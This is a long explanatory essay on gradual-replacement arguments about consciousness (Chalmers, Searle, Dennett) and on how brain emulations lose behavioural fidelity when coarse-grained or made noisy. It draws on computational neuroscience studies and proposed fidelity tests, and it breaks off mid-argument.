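# What happens to experience when a brain emulation is made coarser or noisier

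## What do the classic gradual-replacement arguments claim?

Gradual-replacement arguments are thought experiments in which a person's neurons are swapped, one after another, for artificial parts that do the same job, until no neurons remain. The person's behaviour stays the same throughout, and the question is whether their experience does too. The best-known defenders of these arguments conclude that it does, and that silicon wired up in the right way would produce the same experience as the neurons. Zenon Pylyshyn, Steven Savitt and Tom Cuda had all published replacement scenarios by 1985. The now-standard version comes from the philosopher David Chalmers, whose *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995) used replacement to argue that a brain's organization, not its material, determines what its owner experiences.

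If he is right, a sufficiently faithful copy of a brain running on a computer would have a mental life like the original's. But his argument covers only faithful copies, and it depends on the concepts of experience, emulation, functional organization and grain.

### Experience, emulation, organization and grain

Experience here means what philosophers also call phenomenal consciousness. A creature has it if there is something it is like to be that creature, as Chalmers put it in another 1995 paper, *Facing Up to the Problem*. There is something it is like to have a headache or look at a ripe tomato, but presumably nothing it is like to be a brick. The felt qualities of experience, such as the throb of the headache or the redness of the tomato as it looks to someone, are called qualia.

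A brain emulation is a computation meant to reproduce the workings of a particular brain closely enough to reproduce its mental life. In a roadmap for the technology that grew out of a 2007 workshop in Oxford, the Future of Humanity Institute distinguished emulation from simulation. A simulation reproduces a system's outward results, while an emulation also reproduces the causal process that generates them, at some suitable level of description. Suppose a system with state x(t) follows the rule x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), where I is the input, and produces the output O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system, with its own rules F and G, simulates the first if it yields the same outputs, within some tolerance, from nearly the same starting state and the same inputs. It emulates the first if F is also the same rule as f, except for a one-to-one relabelling of the states. Meeting this definition does not guarantee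 experience. The institute reserved the term "mind emulation" for a brain emulator good enough to produce a mind's phenomenal experience as well, and deliberately set aside the question of when that would happen.

An emulation copies the brain's functional organization, which is the pattern of causal dependence among its parts, inputs and outputs, whatever the parts are made of. According to Chalmers, specifying this organization requires only the number of components, the states each component can be in, and the rules for how each component's next state depends on the previous states of all the components and on the inputs, along with the rules for the outputs. For example, two lamps that can each be on or off have a complete functional organization if they are wired so that at every tick each lamp takes on the state the other had a tick before. Two people raising and lowering flags could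 have the same organization.

Functionalism is the view that mental states depend on organization of this kind. The standard example, used in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004), is pain. On a simple functionalist theory, pain is whatever state tends to result from bodily injury and to produce the belief that something is wrong with the body, the desire to be rid of that state, anxiety, and some wincing or moaning. In humans, a certain kind of nerve activity might play this role. If something quite different played it in a silicon-based Martian, the Martian would be in pain too.

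Grain is how finely a description divides a system into parts, states and moments. The same brain has many functional organizations, depending on the grain. At a very coarse grain, it is a system of two hemispheres; at finer grains, it is a system of some hundred billion neurons, or of molecules. So saying that two systems have the "same organization" means little without specifying the grain, which Chalmers does.

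### Organizational invariance

Chalmers defends the principle of organizational invariance, which holds that if a system has experiences, any other system with the same functional organization, at a fine enough grain, will have qualitatively identical experiences. The two systems must also be in corresponding states, since otherwise a sleeping twin would count as a match for a waking one. Chalmers calls systems that match in both ways functional isomorphs.

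Chalmers counts a level of description as "fine enough" if it determines the system's behavioural capacities and dispositions, meaning everything it does and everything it would do in circumstances that never arise. He thinks the level of neurons is probably fine enough for a human brain and allows that a coarser level might be too. If a coarser description did determine all of a person's behavioural dispositions, then on his view two systems alike at that level would have the same experiences, however much they differed in finer detail.

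The principle concerns what the laws of nature permit in the actual world. Chalmers concedes that a silicon duplicate without experience is conceivable, and perhaps logically possible, just as a world without relativity is conceivable. Andreas Mogensen points out in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that the principle could hold even if only systems made of neurons, glia and the like were conscious, because the laws of nature might prevent other materials from realizing the required organization.

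Some opponents of the view that functional organization determines experience think absent qualia are possible, meaning that a system could have the right organization and feel nothing. Ned Block imagined the population of China arranged to carry out the functional organization of a brain, and found it bizarre to suppose that a group mind would result. John Searle made a similar point with water-pipes and wind machines. Other opponents think inverted qualia are possible, where the duplicate has experiences but sees blue where the original sees red. Chalmers first replies that a lump of 10^11 neurons is intuitively no more likely to have experiences than a well-drilled population, yet it has them. This leaves conflicting intuitions, so he uses gradual replacement to try to resolve the conflict.

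### Robot, Joe and the chain between them

The argument is a reductio. Chalmers grants his opponent the disputed claim and then looks for the place where it becomes hard to believe.

Chalmers asks us to suppose that he has a functional isomorph, made of silicon chips, that has no experience. He calls it Robot and describes a chain of cases leading from himself to Robot. In the first case, a chip with the same input-output behaviour replaces a single neuron, and tiny transducers on the chip convert electrical and chemical signals to digital ones and back. In the second, a chip also replaces a neighbouring neuron, and the two chips communicate through an ordinary digital connection instead of transducers. The silicon region grows until no biochemical mechanism plays an essential part. If glial cells matter for the brain's processing, they are replaced too. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*,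 restated the argument for emulations and described a variant in which a tiny device attaches to each neuron, learns to simulate it, and then takes its place while a computer elsewhere does the processing.

Every system in the chain has the same functional organization, and therefore the same behavioural dispositions. The system at one end has rich experience. Chalmers imagines himself at a basketball game, seeing bright red and yellow uniforms, hearing the crowd shout and feeling his head throb. The argument assumes that the system at the other end has no experience, so experience must disappear somewhere along the chain, either gradually or suddenly.

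If experience vanished at a single step of the replacement, replacing one neuron would eliminate an entire field of experience, and swapping that neuron back and forth would switch the field on and off. This would require a brute discontinuity unlike anything in the known laws of nature, and Chalmers regards it as very improbable.

Experience might instead fade gradually. Chalmers imagines a system about halfway through the replacement, which he calls Joe. Joe's experience has degraded a good deal but is not gone. Where Chalmers sees bright red, Joe perhaps sees a tepid pink. Joe hears the roar of a crowd as a distant rumble and feels a headache as a mild twinge. He has also lost many of the distinctions between shades, because if they all survived until one moment and then vanished together, experience would be disappearing suddenly.

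Yet Joe is a functional isomorph of Chalmers, so he says all the same things. He exclaims about the vivid uniforms and may complain about the noise. If judging is a functional process, he also judges that he is having vivid experiences. He is wrong about nearly everything he is experiencing and cannot discover his error.

Chalmers thinks we should refuse to believe that Joe could be so wrong about his own experience. He accepts that people can be badly mistaken about their experience. Some blind patients deny that they are blind, but their capacity to form beliefs is damaged, and Joe's is intact. He also accepts that experience can fade, as it does when people fall asleep, and that some creatures have less of it, as a dog's colour experience is presumably poorer than a human's. In those cases function is reduced along with experience. A drowsy person does not believe she is wide awake, and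 a dog cannot tell apart all the colours a human can. Joe discriminates wavelengths and reasons as well as anyone, and he pays attention, yet he is hopelessly out of touch with his own experience. Robot is easier to accept than Joe in one respect, because Robot has no conscious subject who could be wrong.

The argument depends on the premise that a rational, attentive subject with undamaged faculties can at least get its own experience roughly right. This is very plausible as a summary of the cases known so far. But those cases all involve ordinary brains, and nobody has ever changed a brain's material while keeping its function fixed. Someone who already believes that the material matters can therefore object that none of the known cases is of the relevant kind. Chalmers accepts that an opponent can resist the argument this way. He presents it as an argument about plausibility and claims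 only that rejecting it requires accepting a less plausible view than one might have expected.

If fading and sudden disappearance are both implausible, the remaining option is that experience stays the same along the whole chain, including in Robot. Chalmers extends the reasoning to Block's population by replacing neurons with tiny people. He then has these people take over one another's tasks, keeping written records, until a single clerk runs the whole system from marks on paper. He concludes that the experience survives as long as the causal organization does, though it does not belong to the clerk.

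Some critics object that the replacement series cannot start if a silicon chip cannot reproduce what a neuron does, perhaps because neural function is not computable. Chalmers replies that in that case no silicon isomorph exists, so the objection does not affect the principle, which is only about isomorphs. The dispute continues. *Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness*, a 2026 paper, lists Peter Godfrey-Smith, Rosa Cao and Ned Block among the philosophers trying to undermine the replacement argument, and gives a different argument that experience can occur in very different materials.

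### Searle's trapped patient

Searle had told a replacement story with a different ending in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), which Dennett (1993) quotes at length in *Review of Searle, The Rediscovery of the Mind*. A patient is going blind as his brain deteriorates. Doctors put silicon chips into his visual cortex, and his sight returns. As the deterioration continues, they add more chips until his whole brain is silicon. Searle grants that it is logically possible that the patient's mental life might continue unaffected, but he calls this empirically absurd. In another outcome he describes, the patient's mental life slowly dies away while he seems perfectly well from the outside. The patient notices his field of experience shrinking. When the doctors hold up a red object, he wants to cry out that he has gone blind, but he hears his own voice, no longer under his control, say that he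 sees a red object.

If this could happen, experience could fade without anyone being mistaken, because the patient would know what was happening but be unable to say so.

Chalmers replies that nothing in the patient's processing could account for this knowledge. His amazement, his wish to cry out and his belief that he can't see are new mental states. Unless one is a very strong dualist, new beliefs must involve some change in processing, even if they never affect behaviour. But the processing has not changed. The surviving neurons are a subset of the original ones, doing what they always did, and those neurons supported the belief that this was a nice basketball game. Searle is unlikely to attribute the extra thoughts to the chips. The patient's horror would therefore have to be independent of everything happening in his head. This seems to me harder to accept than Joe's ignorance, since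 it separates thought, as well as experience, from the brain.

Dennett also objects to how Searle interprets the voice that the fading patient hears but does not control. Searle assumes that there is no experience behind it, but the words might belong to a new consciousness that has taken over the body, uses the patient's name and recalls his memories. Neither the doctors nor the patient could tell whether this had happened. Searle's story therefore gives no reason to think that the silicon lacks experience, even if one accepts everything he asks the reader to imagine.

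### Dancing qualia

The fading argument doesn't rule out inverted qualia, because a half-inverted subject need not be wrong about anything, since he does see a vivid colour where he claims to see one. Chalmers has a second argument for this case, which he thinks is stronger. Suppose his silicon isomorph sees blue where he sees red, and the chain between them is divided into ten equal stretches. Red and blue are too far apart for ten unnoticeable jumps to bridge, so some two systems that differ in at most a tenth of their make-up must have noticeably different experiences. Chalmers takes himself as one of the two and calls the other Bill. He imagines installing the silicon circuit that distinguishes Bill from him in his own head, as a backup to the matching neural circuit, with a switch between them. Flipping the switch makes him like Bill in all relevant respects, so the apple on his desk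 turns from red to blue, and flipping it repeatedly makes the colours dance before his eyes. But his functional organization evolves just as it would have without the switch, so he notices nothing, even while attending closely. Chalmers finds this even harder to accept than Joe's case. The argument also counts against absent qualia, since vivid and tepid experience would alternate unnoticed. He admits that very slight inversions, such as between neighbouring shades of dark red, could escape the argument, and that the swapped portion can't be as large as half the brain, or one might say that the switch creates a new person with no earlier experience to compare.

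### Why Chalmers denies that this is a heap argument

A familiar objection is that replacement arguments commit the sorites fallacy, or fallacy of the heap. If a million grains of sand make a heap, and removing one grain from a heap always leaves a heap, then by repetition a single grain is a heap. That conclusion is false, and "one neuron more or less makes no difference" looks like the same mistake.

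Some statements of the argument do invite the charge. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026), which treats the argument as a challenge to be answered, presents it as an induction: replacing one neuron is a negligible change, so experience remains the same, and if this is repeated until the brain is silicon, the silicon brain must be conscious. In that form, the argument depends entirely on adding up negligible changes, as the sand argument does.

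A heap argument ignores the middle ground between heaps and non-heaps. Chalmers, by contrast, explicitly allows that there could be a continuum between full experience and none, and asks whether anyone could be in the middle of it. He says no because Joe would be massively wrong about himself, not because the steps are small. If Joe were perfectly believable, the argument would fail even though the steps were just as small. The small steps ensure that someone like Joe exists if experience fades, and they make sudden disappearance look arbitrary.

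### When the steps change what the system does

These arguments depend on holding function fixed. In the third ending of Searle's story, the chips leave the patient paralysed but his mental life intact. Chalmers dismisses this case in a note, writing that his principle of organizational invariance "does not even come into play" if the silicon does not duplicate the original organization.

But a copy of a brain could easily be imperfect. A detailed emulation with normal experience could be made slightly cruder at each step, with fewer parts or a little more random error in how the parts respond. After the first few steps, it may still behave, and describe its own experience, almost exactly as before. By the end it can barely do anything, and it would be strange to insist that its experience is unchanged. Chalmers objected to experience fading without any change in function, so his argument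 allows it to fade when someone falls asleep. A slightly degraded emulation falls between the sleeper and Joe, because its workings have changed, but perhaps not in any way that would lead it to report a difference. This leaves open what happens to experience when the steps do not preserve function.

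## How can an emulation be made coarser or noisier step by step?

Engineers would start from a reference emulation, which is detailed, has a low error rate and is assumed to have normal experience. From it they would make a degradation series, in which each emulation is cruder or noisier than the last. The breaking point is the region somewhere along this series where the emulation's behavioural dispositions, including what it would say about its experience, begin to differ noticeably from those of the reference emulation.

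Engineers can make an emulation coarser by replacing a detailed description with one that has fewer parts, states or time steps, which is called coarse-graining. They can make it noisier through noise injection, which adds some probability of random error to how components respond to their inputs. Nobody has emulated a human brain, so nobody has run the full series of steps. But neuroscientists routinely shrink and simplify models of brain tissue because their computers can't hold the full version, and several groups have measured the effects on the models.

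### How much detail is there to lose?

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), the Oxford roadmap that distinguished emulation from simulation, also ranks levels of detail for modeling a brain. It adapts the ranking from one that John Fiala introduced at a workshop. From level 4 to level 10, each level keeps what the previous one represents and adds to it.

| Level | What the model represents |
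|---|---|
| 1 | High-level information processing, as in classic AI |
| 2 | Brain regions and the connections between them |
| 3 | Populations of neurons, with activity averaged over time |
| 4 | Spikes, firing properties and changing synapses |
| 5 | Ion channels, currents and voltages within each neuron |
| 6 | Concentrations of metabolites and neurotransmitters |
| 7 | Concentrations of proteins, and gene expression |
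| 8 | How proteins assemble into complexes |
| 9 | Where those complexes sit inside the cell |
| 10 | The positions of single molecules |
| 11 | Quantum interactions in and between molecules |

In an informal poll, most workshop participants thought that an emulation would need level 4, 5 or 6. Two were more optimistic about cruder models, and two thought that early emulations might need parts of level 8 or 9. Fiala thought that level 4 was the minimum for capturing what is specific to an individual brain, but that level 6 or deeper was probably necessary to capture everything that ion channels and chemical signals contribute. The poll shows only what a few experts thought reasonable in 2007.

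All of these estimates assume what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, meaning that the large, slow processes in a system don't depend on the details of the small, fast ones. In a laser, for example, physicists can accurately predict how the light modes grow and decay without following the atoms. Turbulent fluids have no such separation, so predicting the large eddies requires simulating the small ones too. Sandberg and Bostrom conclude that whole brain emulation is infeasible if brains have no scale separation at any level.

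The reference emulation may itself be a coarse-graining of the brain. Mogensen credits Peter Godfrey-Smith and Rosa Cao with the suggestion that only biological material might be able to realize a brain's exact organization. If that is right, every computer emulation leaves some of that organization out.

Even the reference emulation at the start of the series may leave out some of what neurons do. Neurons switch genes on and off, rebuild their synapses and respond to dozens of chemical messengers. If an emulation leaves out the chemistry that a drug acts on, it will not respond to that drug as the person would have. It would then lack some of the person's behavioural capacities, so Chalmers's principle would not guarantee that it has experience, even before it is made coarser or noisier. Anyone who still believes that the reference emulation has normal experience already accepts that experience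 can survive some loss of functional detail, and has to decide how much.

### When is a coarse description exact?

Some ways of simplifying a system lose nothing that matters to what remains. Let x be the state of the detailed system, and let F be the rule that takes it to its next state. Let c be a map that assigns a coarse state to every detailed state, and let G be the coarse system's own update rule. The coarse-graining is exact when

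c(F(x)) = G(c(x))

for every state x. In other words, updating the detailed system and then summarizing it gives the same result as summarizing it first and then updating the summary. Where the two results differ, the mismatch is the error. If the coarse system takes one step for every k steps of the detailed one, the comparison is between G(c(x)) and the summary of the state after k applications of F.

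The two lamps swap states at every tick. If c counts how many lamps are on, swapping never changes the count, so a coarse system that keeps it constant is exact, even though it no longer represents which lamp is on. If c instead records only the left lamp, no rule G can be correct in every case, because the left lamp's next state depends on the right lamp, which c omits.

An exact coarse-graining can therefore discard a lot of information, but only information that would never affect what it keeps. Scale separation is the hope that brains have a nearly exact coarse-graining at some manageable level of detail.

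Simplifications used in practice are rarely exact. The most common is to lengthen the time step, so that the computer updates every variable less often. Doubling the step typically halves the computation, so engineers have a strong reason to choose a long one.

They can also store each variable with fewer bits. A standard 64-bit number uses 52 bits for its significant digits, while an 8-bit number can take only 256 values. An emulation has so many synapses that using a few bits fewer for each saves a lot of memory.

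Another option is to simplify the shape of each neuron. Detailed models split a cell's branches into thousands of compartments, each with its own voltage. Merging neighbouring compartments gives a whole stretch of branch a single voltage. *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (Linssen and Koene, 2025) reports that the error grows gradually as the number of compartments falls, and that there is no well-established rule for how many are enough.

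The most drastic simplification replaces a whole population of neurons with its average activity. This would be exact if the average determined what the population did next. Equations for averages become much simpler when the population is infinitely large, but van Albada, Helias and Diesmann (2015), in *Scalability of Asynchronous Networks Is Limited by One-to-One Mapping between Effective Connectivity*, point out that real brain networks often contain between 100,000 and 10 million neurons. In one of their examples, fluctuations that the network itself generated were the main source of correlation between neurons until the network reached about 100 million neurons. Using the infinite-population equations for a smaller network would leave out these fluctuations.

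### One neuron at different time steps

The effect of a longer time step is easy to work out for a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, a simple model cell that many large network simulations use. The cell has a voltage V. Input pushes the voltage up, and a leak pulls it back towards zero. When V reaches a threshold, the cell fires and V returns to 0. Between spikes the voltage follows the equation

τ dV/dt = I − V

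where I is the input and τ, the time constant, sets how quickly the cell responds. Let the threshold be 1, let τ be 20 ms, and let the input be a constant 1.2. Starting from 0, the voltage is V(t) = 1.2(1 − e^(−t/20)). It reaches 1 when e^(−t/20) equals 1/6, which happens at t = 20 ln 6, or 35.8 ms. So the cell fires every 35.8 ms, about 28 times a second.

A computer has to calculate the voltage in steps. The simplest method, forward Euler, applies the rate of change at the start of each step to the whole step. With a step of h milliseconds, the new voltage is V + (h/20)(1.2 − V). At 1 ms steps, V first passes the threshold on the 35th step, so the cell fires every 35 ms. At 10 ms steps, V goes from 0 to 0.6, then 0.9, then 1.05, and the cell fires every 30 ms. At 20 ms steps, V reaches 1.2 in one step, and the cell fires every 20 ms.

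The table gives the firing interval in milliseconds for this input and two others.

| Input | Exact | 1 ms steps | 10 ms steps | 20 ms steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 48.0 | 47 | 40 | 20 |
| 1.2 | 35.8 | 35 | 30 | 20 |
| 1.5 | 22.0 | 22 | 20 | 20 |

At 20 ms steps, the new voltage always equals the current input, so the cell keeps no trace of its earlier voltage. It correctly stays silent for any constant input below the threshold, but it responds identically to the three inputs in the table. An observer who tested it only with an input of 1.5 would find it off by about 2 ms and might think it a decent copy. The coarse step has damaged the cell's counterfactual sensitivity, which is its ability to respond correctly to inputs other than the ones it actually receives. Testing whether a coarse emulation still has the same dispositions therefore requires asking how it would respond to inputs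 it never gets.

The size of the error also depends on the input. For an input of 1.2, steps of 5 ms give an interval of 35 ms between spikes, the same as steps of 1 ms, so for that input the cell can be simulated with a fifth as many steps and no loss of accuracy. A better formula would give the correct voltage at the end of every step, but the cell could still fire only at the end of a step. With steps of 10 ms, it would fire every 40 ms instead of every 35.8 ms.

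Simplifications can also interact. Suppose that the computer stores the voltage with 4 bits, as one of 16 equally spaced values from 0 to just below the threshold, and rounds to the nearest value after each step. At 10 ms steps, the cell still fires every 30 ms, but at the finer 1 ms steps it never fires. The voltage increases by less per step as it rises, and at 0.625 the next increase is only about 0.029. That is less than half the gap between neighbouring values, so rounding returns the voltage to 0.625.

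Linssen and Koene warn that individually subtle effects could interact strongly when combined. An emulation can therefore be made coarser in different ways, with different results. Two engineers could start from the same reference emulation, save the same amount of computation and end up with systems that behave quite differently. A small change to an emulation's description can also have large effects, so taking small steps does not guarantee that its behaviour changes smoothly.

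### Noise and what counts as the same behaviour

Suppose that each update of a component goes wrong with probability e, independently of the others. The chance that a run of N updates contains no errors is

(1 − e)^N

With e = 0.01 and N = 1,000, this is about 0.00004, or roughly one run in 23,000. In a brain-sized system, 100 billion simulated neurons updating every millisecond would produce about 100 errors every second, even if each update had only a one-in-a-trillion chance of error.

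If "the same behaviour" meant an identical history of states, an emulation with any appreciable noise would lose it almost immediately. Removing the noise would not solve the problem. Sandberg and Bostrom note that even a system of three neurons can be chaotic, so tiny differences in its starting state grow until two copies behave differently. Since a model never matches its original perfectly, a strict copy of a brain's history is probably impossible. They suggest a softer standard: an emulation is good enough if its errors are smaller than the brain's own noise, because its course is then practically indistinguishable from one the original might have taken.

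This standard fits how people judge one another. Someone who tells the same story on two evenings will use different words, and nobody concludes that she has become a different person. What she would say and do in a given situation, and how often, stays roughly the same. "Same behaviour" in the degradation series therefore has to mean similar dispositions and statistics.

An exact coarse-graining can also be defined for noisy systems. The current coarse state must determine the probability of each possible next coarse state, rather than the next coarse state itself. By this standard, a noisy system can match its original perfectly even though its runs differ.

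Random errors can also do less harm than their number suggests, because a cortical neuron adds up thousands of inputs, and independent errors in those inputs partly cancel out. But Sandberg and Bostrom cite an experiment in which stimulating individual neurons influenced sensory decisions, so the effect of noise depends on where it falls as well as how much there is. Bostrom has also used a thought experiment about a computer with unreliable parts to argue about how much experience a system produces, which is a separate question from whether its behaviour changes.

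### What simulated networks keep when they lose precision

The clearest evidence on lower precision comes from a model of the cortex beneath one square millimetre of brain surface. In *Dynamical Characteristics of Recurrent Neuronal Networks Are Robust Against Low Synaptic Weight Resolution*, Dasbach, Tetzlaff and colleagues (2021) simulated almost 80,000 neurons in eight groups for 15 minutes of biological time. In the reference version, synaptic strengths, called weights, varied continuously around an average. In the coarser versions, the researchers rounded each weight to one of a few values and kept everything else the same, including the wiring and outside input.

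They then compared how fast each neuron fired, how irregular its spikes were and how strongly pairs of neurons fired together. Because the model generates its wiring at random, they also measured how much two versions of the reference network differ. They treated a coarsened network as accurate if it differed from its reference by no more than that.

When the researchers spaced the permitted values evenly over a wide range, the network needed about 16 values, or 4 bits, to pass. Three values did better than four because the spread of the rounded weights happened to come close to that of the originals. When they then chose the permitted values so that the average and the spread always matched those of the original weights, two values were enough. In a version where neurons also differed in how many inputs they received, a single value for each class of synapse was enough.

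The individual spikes came at different times in the coarsened networks, as one would expect if the dynamics are chaotic. Only the statistics survived.

Dasbach and colleagues also took the reference network's output and shuffled each neuron's spikes in time, which destroys any real coordination between neurons. They could not distinguish the correlations in the shuffled data from those in the original output using 10 seconds of activity, but they could using 15 minutes. A brief test of a degraded emulation may therefore miss a difference that a longer one would reveal.

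This result shows that a network can tolerate very coarse weights if the coarsening preserves the right averages, but it may not extend to a brain emulation. The network was less than a millionth the size of a human brain, its synapses never changed, and it stored no memories and performed no task. A person's memories plausibly depend on which particular synapses are strong. Replacing all those synapses with average ones might preserve normal firing patterns but erase everything the person had learned.

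Studies of learning are therefore a better guide to this part of the problem. Pfeil, Potjans and colleagues (2012), in *Is a 4-Bit Synaptic Weight Resolution Enough?*, gave a single neuron inputs from two groups of ten neurons. Only one group tended to fire in synchrony. The synapses followed a standard learning rule that strengthens an input when its spikes come just before the receiving neuron's. The neuron gradually came to favour the synchronous group, whether the weights were precise or limited to 4 bits.

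It succeeded only because the researchers worked around the rounding problem that silenced the single cell above. One pair of spikes changes a weight so little that rounding to 4 bits can erase the change, and some weights then never move. The researchers made each synapse accumulate the effect of many spike pairs before updating its weight. They preferred 36 pairs. With 15 or fewer, some weights got stuck, and with more than about 200, the jumps were so large that some values were never reached. An 8-bit weight could register the effect of a single pair.

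*Reward-based learning under hardware constraints* found that 4-bit weights limited the performance of a network that learned from rewards, while 6-bit weights did about as well as continuous ones. Making the weight changes probabilistic brought the 4-bit network to nearly the same level. A change too small to register every time could still happen some of the time, so it came out right on average. The added randomness made up for a lack of precision here, which is another reason to doubt that every step in a degradation series makes the emulation worse.

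*An Adaptive STDP Learning Rule for Neuromorphic Systems* reports that low-resolution weights reduced performance in a pattern-recognition task, but that with a modified learning rule, 4-bit weights performed as well as more precise ones. In *A compound memristive synapse model for statistical learning through STDP*, a network whose synapses were effectively either on or off still learned recognizable, though noisy, versions of the digits it was trained on.

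These are small networks doing simple tasks, and the modified ones worked because their designers noticed the damage and compensated for it. A degradation series could include such repairs at each step or leave them out. With repairs, the emulation would probably get through more steps before it broke down.

### What happens when the network shrinks

Removing neurons or synapses does more damage than rounding weights. Suppose each neuron in a network has K inputs from the others, each of strength J. If K falls, the network's influence on itself weakens unless J rises. Van Albada and colleagues showed that, apart from some special cases, this influence and the correlations over time in the neurons' activity determine each other. The influence is roughly proportional to J times K, so to keep the correlations the same with half as many inputs, each input has to be twice as strong.

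But a few strong inputs make a neuron's voltage fluctuate more than many weak ones do. The variance of the voltage is proportional to J²K, so halving K and doubling J doubles it. The modeller can offset the increase by reducing the fluctuations from outside the network, but only until none are left. If half of the variance comes from outside, K can't fall below half its original value without changing either the average activity or the correlations.

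Another approach makes J proportional to 1/√K, which keeps the fluctuations constant but changes the network's influence on itself. When van Albada and colleagues enlarged a network from 10,000 to 50,000 neurons this way, it began to oscillate strongly. Van Albada, Schrader and colleagues noted in *Influence of different types of downscaling on a cortical microcircuit model* (2013) that if there are fewer neurons but each has the same number of inputs, the neurons share more of their inputs, which increases the correlations.

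In *A case study in the functional consequences of scaling the sizes*, Joglekar, Chariker and colleagues (2019) shrank a realistic model of part of a monkey's primary visual cortex, which had about 36,000 neurons in its main layer. The model performs a recognizable function, since neurons in this area respond strongly to stripes at one angle and weakly to stripes at right angles to it. It was reduced to a half, a quarter and so on, down to one forty-ninth of its original size. The remaining neurons lost most of their inputs from within the cortex but kept their usual input from the eyes.

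Shrunk to half its original size with no other change, the model still distinguished between the angles of the stripes. At a quarter of the original size, the next size the researchers tried, it no longer did, so the ability did not weaken gradually in proportion to the number of missing neurons. In the quarter-size model, excitatory neurons that normally fired about 15 times a second fired 150 to 300 times a second.

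They then adjusted the synaptic weights to bring the average firing rates back to normal. In models down to one-sixteenth of the original size, no weight had to change by more than a factor of about 2.4. In the full model, neurons fired about 4 times as fast for their preferred angle as for the perpendicular one. With the adjustment, this ratio was still 3 at one-sixteenth of the original size and about 2 at one forty-ninth.

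But the small models worked differently from the large one. In the full model, 84% of the excitatory current into the responding neurons came from other cortical neurons, and 11% came directly from the relay that carries signals from the eyes. At one forty-ninth of the size, 11% came from other cortical neurons and 62% from the relay. The cortex now mostly passed on its input instead of transforming it. The gamma rhythm, a fast rhythm that normally appears when groups of neurons fire together, was weaker at a quarter of the size and absent at one-sixteenth.

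The small model also lost some fine distinctions. The inputs from the eyes favoured six angles, including 30° and 60° but not 45°. In the full model, interactions within the cortex still led many neurons to prefer stripes at 45°. In the model at one-sixteenth of the size, few neurons preferred 45°, and most of those that should have done so favoured angles near 30° or 60° instead.

A brain emulation could degrade in the same way. It might still do roughly the right thing while its internal interactions weakened and its input determined more of its activity. Whether that would affect its experience depends on whether experience requires the interactions themselves or only what they help the system do.

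### Testing for the breaking point

Finding the breaking point requires testing the emulations. Linssen and Koene define an emulation's fidelity as how closely it corresponds to the person it came from, and they propose measuring it with a large battery of tests. Some would directly measure properties of the network, such as its firing rates, the intervals between spikes, synchrony and its response to stimulation. These could reveal problems like the artificial synchrony that appears when the time step is too long.

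Others would test what the emulated person can do. Linssen and Koene list standard psychological tests of planning, attention, language, motor skill and social understanding, and tests of specific personal memories. In the N-back task, for example, a person watches a series of letters and responds whenever the current one matches the letter a fixed number of places earlier. Increasing that number makes the task harder, so the task could reveal a slight loss of working memory that would not show up in conversation.

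The emulation should match the original person's scores, even where those are low. If the person was dyslexic, the emulation should be too. An emulation that scored higher than the person would also have diverged from the original.

Linssen and Koene acknowledge that uploading might change someone's personality or goals simply because it changes their existence so radically. That would make it hard to tell whether a difference in scores came from poor fidelity. The degradation series mostly avoids this problem, because each emulation can be compared with the reference emulation, which has already gone through that change.

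Sandberg and Bostrom list some broader standards that could help describe how far an emulation has degraded. The strictest behavioural standard requires that people who knew the person well could not tell whether answers came from the original or the emulation. A less demanding standard requires the emulation's activity to resemble that of the original brain more than that of any other brain. A weaker one requires only the full range of behaviour and learning typical of a human being. An emulation could be recognizable as a person but not as a particular person, and it would presumably go on making claims about its experience.

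No set of tests can cover all of an emulation's dispositions, though. Linssen and Koene call even a comprehensive battery "a necessary, but not sufficient criterion" for fidelity. They add that running an emulation for a long time at too low a fidelity might damage it. Two emulations that pass the same tests today could therefore behave differently a year from now, as small errors in learning accumulate.

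The breaking point is therefore a range of steps rather than a single one. Its position depends on how long and difficult the tests are and how large a difference the testers count as noticeable. Because it reflects only behavioural dispositions, a degraded emulation could pass every test after losing its internal rhythms, much as the shrunken visual cortex kept its preference for angles after losing its gamma rhythm.

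## Does experience stay constant until behaviour changes?

An emulation might keep its full experience until the breaking point, when it stops behaving normally. The argument for this view adapts Chalmers's case of Joe, a half-silicon man who would be wrong about nearly everything he experiences if his experience had faded while his behaviour stayed normal. In the degradation series, the material stays the same but the workings change, which makes the argument stronger in one way and weaker in another.

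### The argument from accurate judgement

Suppose engineers have emulated a woman called Mira. The reference emulation has normal experience. The engineers have since made it coarser and noisier in several hundred small steps, without yet reaching the breaking point. Watching a basketball game, this degraded Mira says that the uniforms are bright red and the crowd is loud. Asked anything else about what she sees, hears or feels, she would answer much as the reference emulation would. The argument that her experience is intact goes like this:

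1. The reference emulation judges its own experience roughly correctly.
2. Before the breaking point, degraded Mira makes nearly the same judgements in the same situations.
3. If her experience had faded a great deal, many of those judgements would be badly wrong.
4. A rational, attentive subject whose faculties are working is not badly wrong about her own experience.
5. So her experience has not faded a great deal.

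Chalmers's opponents can object that silicon is the wrong material for experience, but this objection doesn't apply to Mira if we accept the first premise, because every emulation in the series runs on the same kind of computer. If her experience fades, the cause must be something about how she works.

But Mira now works differently. Chalmers could insist that nothing was wrong with Joe, because Joe was functionally identical to a healthy person. Mira has lost some precision, so an opponent can suggest that she has also lost some of her ability to judge her own experience.

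The changes also reopen the possibility of Searle's trapped patient, who knows he is going blind but can't say so. Chalmers ruled him out because the patient's processing had not changed, but Mira's has. Still, to know that her sight was fading and never show it, Mira would need an organized set of states that tracked the loss but had no effect on anything she would ever say. Rounding errors, random misfires and lost detail are unlikely to create such a set.

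If a coarse-graining is exact, part by part, and what it keeps still determines everything Mira would do, then the reference emulation and the coarse one share an organization at that level. Chalmers's principle already implies that they have the same experience, so the argument about judgement is needed only for other coarse-grainings.

### Switching in the middle of a conversation

The dancing-qualia argument has a counterpart too. Engineers run two versions of the part of Mira's brain that handles colour, a fine one from the reference emulation and a coarse one from further along the series. Both receive the same signals from the rest of her brain, but only one at a time sends signals back. The engineers switch between them every few seconds while Mira looks at an apple and chats about it with a friend. If the coarse version supports only a washed-out red, the apple keeps changing between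 pale and vivid as she looks at it, yet she says no when her friend asks whether it looks any different.

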